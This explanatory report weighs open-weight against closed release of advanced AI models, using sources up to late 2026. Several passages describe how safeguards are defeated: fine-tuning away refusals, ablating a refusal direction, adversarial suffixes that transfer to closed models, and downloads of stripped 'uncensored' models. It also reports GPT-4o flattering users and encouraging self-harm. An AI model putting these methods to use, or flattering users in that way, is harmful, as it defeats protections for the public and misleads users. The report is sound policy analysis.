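# Open and closed release of advanced AI models: the arguments, the risks and the decisions made so far

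## What is released, and who can use it

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it and in what form. It can publish the model for anyone to download, keep it on its own computers and sell access over the internet, or limit it to a few partners or its own staff. People usually call this the choice between open and closed AI. The choice matters more as models improve, because many of their abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief break in. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the underlying tension as between concentrating power in a few rich organisations and controlling the risks of misuse.

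### What a model consists of

The word "model" covers several things that a developer can publish or withhold separately. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, trillions of them in the largest models. To get an answer, a user also needs the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, and the inference code, which is the program that runs a question through the architecture. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts all three together as the model. The weights are the expensive part because they come from training, which only well-funded developers can afford at the largest scale.

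Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines for as long as they like, without being monitored. They can also change it through fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further using far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital could use fine-tuning to teach a model the style of its records. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

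With the training data and training code, a group that had enough computing power could rebuild something close to the model, or build a variant with some of the data left out, and a researcher could look for the origin of a bias. Even published data is not easy to inspect. Solaiman noted in 2023 that few tools existed for analysing datasets of that size. Documentation, often in a standard format called a model card, gives test results, known risks and an account of how the developer chose the data. It helps outsiders judge a model but does not enable them to run it.

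Developers can release almost any combination of a model's components. *AI openness*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the examples of a developer that publishes inference code but not the weights, and one that shares the weights with little documentation.

### The range of release options

Solaiman based her scheme on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. She wrote it at Hugging Face, which funded the work and runs the main site where developers share open models. Her six levels of release are fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open.

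At the closed end, only the developer's own staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind its language model Gopher, but at first neither company let outsiders use them. In such cases the public sees only the samples the developer picks, which are weak evidence of the model's abilities or biases.

Access for selected partners comes next, often as the first step of a staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users, or publishes smaller versions first, and watches what happens before going further. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. The method works only if nothing meant for a later stage gets out early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion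 as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after twelve days.

A hosted service lets the public use a model through a website or an app while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such a model is usually called closed because people can use it only through a service the developer controls. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are familiar examples. Users enter a prompt and receive an output, and researchers can do little more.

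An application programming interface, or API, lets customers' software send requests to the hosted model. Some APIs accept only questions, as OpenAI's did when it first offered GPT-3. Others let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, which gives them an adapted version without the files. An API can provide structured access, which means that people use or study a model in controlled conditions while the developer keeps the weights. Outsiders can still learn some things about the model. Researchers worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API, using a testing tool from the collective EleutherAI. Competitors can also collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation.

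An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer no longer controls that copy. Some developers ask people to apply before they download, but Solaiman judged this restriction unreliable because a recipient can pass the files on.

Fully open projects publish every component. BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers, did this with its language model BLOOM, and EleutherAI published its models and its training dataset, the Pile.

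Models can move along the range. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own hosted service in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives 4 November as the weights' release date.

### Why open-weight and open-source differ

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The phrase tends to overstate what the public gets, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, complain. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative tried to settle the matter with its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms are worth little without the materials, so the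 developer must also publish:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data requirement is a compromise. A developer must share the data it may lawfully pass on, and must tell people where to find data that is public or for sale. It may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, if it describes them in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without all of its data. They have a point about reproduction, and the Initiative accepts that its definition does not require it.

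Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, is open-weight but not open-source. In July 2026, the company released the model's full weights, a detailed technical report and three pieces of its infrastructure software, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). It used a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, so anyone can download K3, run it and alter it. The release did not include the training data or the complete training code, and without them a user cannot rebuild K3 or trace what it learned from.

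K3 is typical in this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The models that do meet the standard come mostly from research groups. When volunteers tested the Initiative's definition, OLMo from the research institute AI2 and EleutherAI's Pythia passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. The Initiative stresses that these results were a trial of the definition and do not certify any model.

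### What licences can and cannot restrict

A licence sets out what a recipient may lawfully do with the files. Some licences allow nearly everything. Responsible AI Licences forbid a list of uses, and BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both have licences of this kind. Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open, but the Open Source Initiative thinks it would probably meet the Initiative's definition only if its makers changed the licence. That definition permits no limits on use, even bans on harmful uses, though it does let a licence require anyone who modifies the system to share the new version under the same terms.

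Licence restrictions are hard to enforce. The owner has to learn of the breach, find out who is responsible and pay for a legal case, and it cannot see what people do with weights on their own machines. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply, but other users may not. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

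It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on the question. It refers to "terms" for weights rather than a "licence" because a licence may turn out to be the wrong legal instrument. Developers still write their own licences. K3 came out under the modified MIT licence, but the download page for its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to that model.

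### Who leads, and what the largest open models need

On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka measured it at 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, counting to the day its weights came out. Rankings vary with the measure. Google's Gemini 4 models held the top places in late November in blind votes by users of the website Arena, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

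Users may get the weights for free, but they still have to pay for the hardware to run them. K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out the necessary hardware, reports that the official instructions for vLLM, a common program for serving models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of its B200s. Moonshot itself advised 64 accelerator chips, which would cost about 25.6 million yuan at the prices in 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026). The figures may differ because serving many customers takes more hardware than loading the model. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) reports that a hobbyist ran K3 on a home server with two consumer graphics cards, but at only about three tokens (fragments of words) a second.

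*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a released model is useful only to people with the hardware, money and skill to work with it. Distillation helps somewhat, and the paper mentions small distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that fit on a personal computer. Many people rely on a hosting company to use the largest models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count.

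### What a developer can do after release

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the model, chiefly refusals of dangerous requests, and place others around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. A developer that hosts its own model can use all of these, because every request passes through its servers. It can check questions and answers for dangerous content, limit how much one customer generates, ask for proof of identity, search logs for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty. These controls fail fairly often, since users find wordings that get past refusals and some have undone safeguards through fine-tuning APIs. But the developer can see at least some of the failures and respond to them.

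Publishing the weights removes that position between the user and the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer loses. The developer has no logs to read or accounts to ban, and users can switch off any filter supplied with the weights. Refusals inside the model are somewhat harder to remove. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for the effort needed to undo a model's safeguards once its weights are available. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning defeats any of these safeguards.

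Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 that illustrate the difference. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and advise people to switch, but it could not replace the copies they already had.

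The copies also change as users fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, which others then build on. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by late 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). A correction to the original reaches a derived model only if its maintainers choose to adopt it.

Companies other than the developer have some control over access to open-weight models. A hosting company can filter requests and ban customers, and a site such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. The cost of hardware also limits who can run a model of K3's size. But anyone who has the files and enough machines can avoid all these limits, and the developer cannot stop them.

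The same permanence helps legitimate users. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model locally can keep using the same version, whereas customers of a hosted service depend on what the developer offers.

The marginal risk of an irreversible release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. *AI openness* argues that this risk may be small where closed commercial services already offer the same abilities widely, and larger where a model brings powerful new abilities with few safeguards. It also warns that if each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, tolerance for harm can gradually rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

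## The case for open release

Publishing a model's weights was normal practice before it became controversial. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analysts RedMonk, traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and notes that OpenAI released the first GPT with its weights in 2018. OpenAI held back GPT-2 the next year. Once companies saw how much they could earn by selling access, more of them kept their weights private. Defenders of open release today include researchers who want to preserve the earlier practice and companies whose business benefits from it.

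### Zuckerberg's essay of 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, on the day Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 models. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had. Large computer companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux overtook them because it cost less and anyone could modify it. He argued that developers want to train models on their own data, keep that data private, and avoid a supplier who can change the price or the terms. He put the cost of running the largest Llama 3.1 model at about half that of a closed model such as GPT-4o.

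He openly acknowledged that open release served Meta's interests. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not cut into its revenue. It also did not want to depend on a competitor's platform, as it had depended on Apple's.

Zuckerberg argued that openness would reduce accidents because many people could examine the models. He expected governments and large companies, with far more computing power, to restrain small attackers who deliberately misused them. He also doubted that secrecy would keep models from hostile states, since a spy can carry one out on a thumb drive.

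A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, saying Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In spring 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. His arguments may still be right, but one of their premises, that a company with no need to sell access will keep giving its best models away, now looks weaker.

### The letter of July 2026

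The fullest recent statement of the case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July in response to a dispute over Chinese models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the company of building it by distilling an American model. Within a week, by RedMonk's account, officials were floating sanctions and a ban on the use of Chinese models by American companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026).

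The signatories compare AI to software in the 1980s, when pioneers challenged the belief that software could advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Open-source software now runs most of the internet and many American military systems. The signatories argue that the United States faces a similar choice with AI, and should judge its lead by how widely the technology spreads through the economy. They expect open weights to let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They also expect open weights to make developers, cloud companies and chipmakers compete harder, and to let customers keep their data and adapt a model to their needs without being tied to one supplier.

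Some advocates of open release concede that it carries "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe. Outsiders may be unable to see when a closed model fails, thieves can break in, and if a country relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

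That answer addresses only part of what the signatories concede. Theft and hidden faults can make a closed model dangerous, but that does not mean an open model is less dangerous. The only misuse they discuss is cyberattack. They do not mention biological weapons or say whether any ability would be too dangerous to publish.

At the end of the letter, the signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules. The letter does not mention China, whose models had set off the dispute.

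The first 25 signatories were:

- the large technology companies Dell Technologies, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir;
- the AI companies Arcee AI, Arena, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection;
- the software, security and communications companies Box, CrowdStrike, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx;
- the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator;
- Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation;
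- the minerals company Mariana Minerals, and the American Innovators Network, a lobby group.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of the letter urging U.S. support for open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on 25 July, counted OpenAI among 32 signatories, and RedMonk reports that Google joined at about the same time. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's page for it, which also lists Amazon, AMD, Intel, SpaceX and Siemens. Anthropic did not sign. According to the summary in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never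 advocated a ban on open-weight models but did want a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

### Cost, access and competition

The economic argument for open release is that competition lowers the price of using a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it no longer sets the price of access alone, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, and the companies that host the model do not have to recover the cost of training it.

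In the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026), Patrick Grady argues that open models can win buyers on cost, speed and ease of customisation, though he accepts that closed models do better on the most demanding tests. His argument depends on most work not needing the strongest model. RedMonk's figures for the summer of 2026 give it some support. Kimi K3 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one widely used index. It cost roughly half as much as Opus 4.8 and about a third as much as the stronger Claude Fable 5. But K3 came only tenth on another index, which tests models on practical work.

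The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) cites research estimating that if users had switched from closed to open models in 2025, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent and consumers would have saved $25 billion that year. This saving is hypothetical because most users did not switch, and some probably had reasons that a price comparison leaves out, such as reliability, support or the cost of changing systems.

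Adoption is easier to observe, although every measure of it has a flaw:

| Measure | Figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using open-source AI tools, 2025 | about half of more than 700 surveyed | counts tools of every kind as well as models |
| Chinese open-weight models' share of business use on OpenRouter | 4.5 per cent in early 2025, 63 per cent by summer 2026 | covers customers who already shop among many models |
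| Downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | more than three million a month | one user or automated system can download many times |

The survey figure comes from McKinsey, as cited in Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025). More than three-quarters of the businesses surveyed planned to use more open-source AI, and those that saw AI as vital to their future were over 40 per cent more likely than others to use open-source AI already. RedMonk took the OpenRouter shares from a single report. Together the figures show that many businesses find open models useful, but not how much money those businesses saved or earned.

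In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments would require licences for large models. He said some of those companies would rather not compete with open source. On this view, a safety rule that only rich companies can meet also protects them from cheaper rivals. This may well be true of some rules, whether or not the dangers are real.

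Competition from open models will last only if someone keeps paying to train them. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." According to RedMonk, Nvidia can recover the cost by selling chips and IBM by selling services, while Chinese developers have state support. CSET adds that free models could reduce the revenue of companies that sell access, and their incentive to invest in expensive research. Low prices today are therefore weak evidence that open models will stay near the frontier.

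### Control over data and suppliers

A hospital, bank or ministry that uses a hosted model sends its questions to an outside company, often in another country. The supplier can raise its prices, change the model or close the account. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself avoids all of this. Zuckerberg made this argument in 2024, and it is probably the strongest one for governments. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

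Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a small model running inside a machine avoids the delay and possible connection failures of using a remote data centre. A round trip to a data centre can take tens of milliseconds, which is too slow for steering a car or a search-and-rescue drone. The essay also argues that open weights let anyone build specialised software around a model, but this is a weaker point because customers of a closed model's API can do much the same.

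An organisation gets this independence only if it can afford to run the model itself. If it rents a copy of K3 from a hosting company, its data still goes to that company, although it can move to another host without changing models. It also has no control over the next version, which the developer may decide not to publish.

### Research that needs the weights

In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026), David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, compares the present dispute with the one over software in the 1980s. He argues that today's models are unfinished and their methods unsettled, so closing the field now would cut off shared knowledge when it matters most.

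Access to a model's weights lets researchers study how it produces its answers. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Someone with the weights can record and alter these activations and see how the answer changes, while a customer of a hosted service normally sees only the answer.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this kind of access in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the average activations of thirteen open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave them a single direction, meaning a particular pattern of change in the activations. Erasing this pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment helped explain how refusal works and why it is fragile, but it also gave people who want to remove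 refusals a method that takes little compute.

Outside research on open models can also show the developers of closed models faults in their own systems. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to calculate which strings of odd characters would make it comply with harmful requests. Many of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude.

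Some of this research can be done without downloading a model's weights. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, though the effect also appeared in an open Qwen model. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) later studied open models and found a direction in their activations that could be removed to suppress most of the bad behaviour. That work required access to the weights, although API access had been enough to discover the problem.

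Closed developers can do such work on their own models, and could let selected outsiders do it. Publishing the weights lets researchers work without anyone's permission, and lets others repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. But CSET points out that many academics lack the computing power to use large models rigorously. Researchers who have only the weights also cannot test how different training would have changed the result.

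### The analogy with open-source software

Supporters of open release base their safety argument, like their economic one, on the history of software. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the safety argument for open software as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Someone reads the code, finds the faulty line and proposes a correction. Others check it, the maintainers add it to the official version, and users install the update. The signatories of the 2026 letter expect AI to benefit in the same way, as many outside researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

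Nobody can read model weights as a programmer reads code, and the cause of a bad answer may be spread across a great many numbers. 王智远 (2026), in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信*, a Chinese commentary on the letter, objects that the signatories have quietly replaced "readable, therefore safe" with "testable, therefore safe". The criticism is fair, because testers can show that a model has a fault but not that it has no others, and finding a fault does not tell them how to repair it.

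Repairs to a model are also harder to distribute than repairs to ordinary software. Old copies of both stay in use until someone updates them, but a software patch can change a few lines and leave the rest alone. Correcting a model usually means training it further, which may alter its behaviour elsewhere, so careful users have to test it again. Those who fine-tuned the old version must repeat their work on the new one. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI policy, warned in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to all the products built on it.

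Users' motives for installing a fix also differ. A company installs a security patch because the flaw endangers the company. If a model's flaw is that it will help someone plan an attack, the person who would need to install the fix is the attacker, who has every reason to keep the old copy.

Defenders of openness can reasonably answer the first objection by saying that people can study and edit weights even if they cannot read them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues found which parts of an open model mattered most when it recalled a fact, then edited the weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Methods like this explain only fragments of a model, but outsiders can use them on an open model and test it as often as they like. With a closed model, they must largely trust the developer's account. Safeguards on closed models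 can also hinder security work. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to investigate a break-in in July 2026 after Claude models had refused much of the work.

Seger thinks people overstate how irreversible a release is, because if the main download sites removed a dangerous model, most casual users could no longer get it, though a determined attacker still could.

The software analogy therefore works better for accidents than for misuse. If outside testers find that a model gives wrong drug doses, hospitals will want the warning and the corrected version. Publicizing a dangerous ability may help defenders prepare, but anyone who has a copy of the model can still use that ability.

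Some scholars think the analogy with software has also shaped the debate by making openness sound good in itself. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue that AI took the idea of openness from software, along with its favourable associations and assumptions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer to judge each component of an AI system separately, because opening one may serve some public goals but harm others.

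### Power and the public good

For some supporters, the main danger is that a few companies will control a technology everyone depends on. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, expects people to get most of their information through AI systems. In a statement quoted by CSET, he judged the near-term danger of leaving those systems in private hands to be considerably greater than that of a catastrophe from the misuse of open models. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, warns of "digital feudalism" if speculative risks keep the best models behind paywalls. LeCun's comparison depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, and people who want to hold models back disagree with him about that.

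Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that central control of advanced AI would leave a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and sees why that makes central control attractive. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a shared research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies.

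Konwinski's proposal is close to the argument that AI models should be a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can easily be excluded. Published weights nearly fit this definition because a copy costs almost nothing and anyone may take one. Such goods can be very valuable. A Harvard working paper cited by Tech Policy Press, for example, valued open-source software at more than $8 trillion.

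Seger makes a practical version of the argument, describing open source as a common resource that people draw on and feel obliged to add to. She particularly credits open-source AI communities with working out how to fit the abilities of very large models into much smaller ones, which companies then adopted for their own products. Demos, the British think tank where she became director of technology policy, published a report in 2025 urging the United Kingdom to open up models, data, computing power and safety tools. In Mozilla's summary of the report, countries that cannot outspend the United States or China could gain more by collaborating.

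Publishing a model's weights may not be enough to make it a public good, because people need other resources to use them. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call for public institutions to provide the computing power, further training and oversight that a published model needs. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise distinguishes an open licence from access for the people who need a system most. When it was published, no AI system had yet been formally recognised under the existing standard for digital public goods.

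Seger believes that open release does more good than harm in the vast majority of cases, but not for every model. She reports that people on all sides usually agree, when pressed, that somebody might one day build a system that should not be available for download. They disagree about when that will be and which abilities would justify holding it back. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that for some highly capable models likely to arrive in the near future, the risks of open release could be extreme enough to outweigh its benefits.

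## The case for keeping the most powerful models closed

Most people who want to hold some models back do not object to open release as such. They worry about a few abilities, and about the fact that a developer who publishes a model with one of them cannot correct the mistake. Step by step, their argument is:

1. A developer cannot recall weights that it has published.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
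3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies.
4. Some abilities would let a few people do very large harm.
5. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of models with such abilities.

Seger and colleagues make this case most fully in a 2023 paper. Its best-known public defenders are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists whose research laid the groundwork for today's models. Dario Amodei, who heads a company that sells access to closed models, restated much of the case in July 2026.

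### Copies that nobody can call back

An open release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. In 2023 a model's files usually came to less than 256 gigabytes, so people could share them easily and without trace. Kimi K3's files are about six times that size, but they still fit on one ordinary hard drive. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and somebody leaked them a week later.

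Legitimate users, as well as attackers, may refuse a corrected version of a model, because safety updates often remove abilities. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and has good reason to keep the version that still produces it.

Weights can also get out when nobody meant to publish them. The argument for withholding weights because they cannot be recalled once published assumes that developers can keep them secure. Zuckerberg challenged that assumption with his remark that a spy can carry a model out on a thumb drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that Bengio leads, found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. Thieves would probably get a stronger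 model than any open one, could remove its safeguards, and would have no reputation or business to protect. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

Those who want to withhold models respond to the risk of theft by arguing that developers should guard them much better. Bengio complained in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that the leading laboratories lacked a strong culture of security. A second answer is that a foreign intelligence service that steals a model may well keep it to itself, whereas published weights reach criminals and disturbed individuals who could never have carried out the theft. This is a good answer to fears of terrorism, but it does not help against hostile states, and it fails completely if the thief puts the files online.

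### Safeguards and monitoring

Some safeguards take almost no effort to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Undoing a model's trained refusals takes fine-tuning, which they thought someone could do after a graduate course in machine learning. Giving a model a new dangerous ability is harder, because someone has to collect suitable examples first.

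Many users no longer need even that much skill, because they can download models that other people have already stripped of their refusals. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points to thousands of these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Modified open-weight image generators have also become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Developers are trying to build models that resist this kind of tampering, with uncertain results so far.

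Once people run their own copies of a model, the developer also can't monitor how they use it or check how they fine-tune it. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the developer can inspect the training examples and refuse the dangerous ones.

Closed models can be misused too, which is an objection to the premises about both safeguards and monitoring. If a hosted model's protections also fail, publishing the weights may change less than advocates of closed models assume. The Decoder notes that AI companies can already see attempts at misuse in their usage data. Bengio accepts that people can abuse closed models, but argues that attacks on open ones are much easier to find. The usage data also support the case for closed models to some extent, since companies know about these attempts only because they can monitor use. But companies cannot count the misuse they fail to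 recognise, so nobody knows how much protection monitoring gives.

Seger and colleagues doubted that the cost of running a model would keep attackers out. They estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most about six cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one serious flaw in a power company's software may need only a few good answers. A model as large as K3 takes far more hardware to run than Llama 2 did, which should deter amateurs, but a criminal group with money can rent the machines.

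### Abilities that could cause a catastrophe

The losses of control described so far apply to harmless models too. The case for withholding depends on some models having abilities so dangerous that these losses become unacceptable. Seger and colleagues call a risk extreme if it involves significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their main examples are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Earlier work they cite illustrates the scale with examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

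In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached this level, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might. Based on its own testing that year, Anthropic described the effect of language models on the misuse of biology as "likely small today" and expected a larger one within two or three years.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, collects the evidence on biological risks. In one test, leading models outperformed virologists on practical laboratory problems, and a policy study described models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to obtain biological weapons. On cyberattacks, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.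 The evidence on hacking is stronger because those flaws were in real software, while a high score on laboratory questions does not show that a novice could grow and release a virus.

Defenders get the same models, so the argument also depends on attackers gaining more from them. To assess this, Seger and colleagues use a framework from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and how easily defenders can find and spread a remedy. The answers usually favour publication for ordinary software, but Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openly releasing advanced AI would help attackers more, because remedies are slow to find, often incomplete and hard to distribute.

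Supporters of this view cite biology most often. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years to produce and deliver even in the best case. Bengio adds that states have rarely used such weapons because a pathogen can spread back to the people who released it. That risk would not deter a person or an AI system whose goal is to kill as many people as possible.

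Hinton has likened the open release of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). The law professor Lawrence Lessig also used nuclear weapons as a comparison when he dismissed the analogy with open-source software (Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*). The comparison conveys the scale of the fear but leaves out the fact that language models, unlike nuclear weapons, may have many uses in places such as hospitals. Bengio's comparison fits better. He asked whether anyone should publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Like a model, a DNA sequence is information that people can copy for almost nothing, and scientists publish most sequences without hesitation.

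### Where the line falls

The case for keeping models closed applies only to those above some level of danger, and most of its defenders say so. Seger and colleagues write that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", and expect that some of these could become safe to release later, as safety methods and society's preparedness improve. Bengio thought in 2024 that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, because it let academics do safety research on models too weak to cause a catastrophe. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that openness was "not a black and white thing" and that his own research group used open models. He also said that open models help share power more widely. Hinton has been less precise. His 2024 call to regulators was about "big models", and size is a poor guide to danger.

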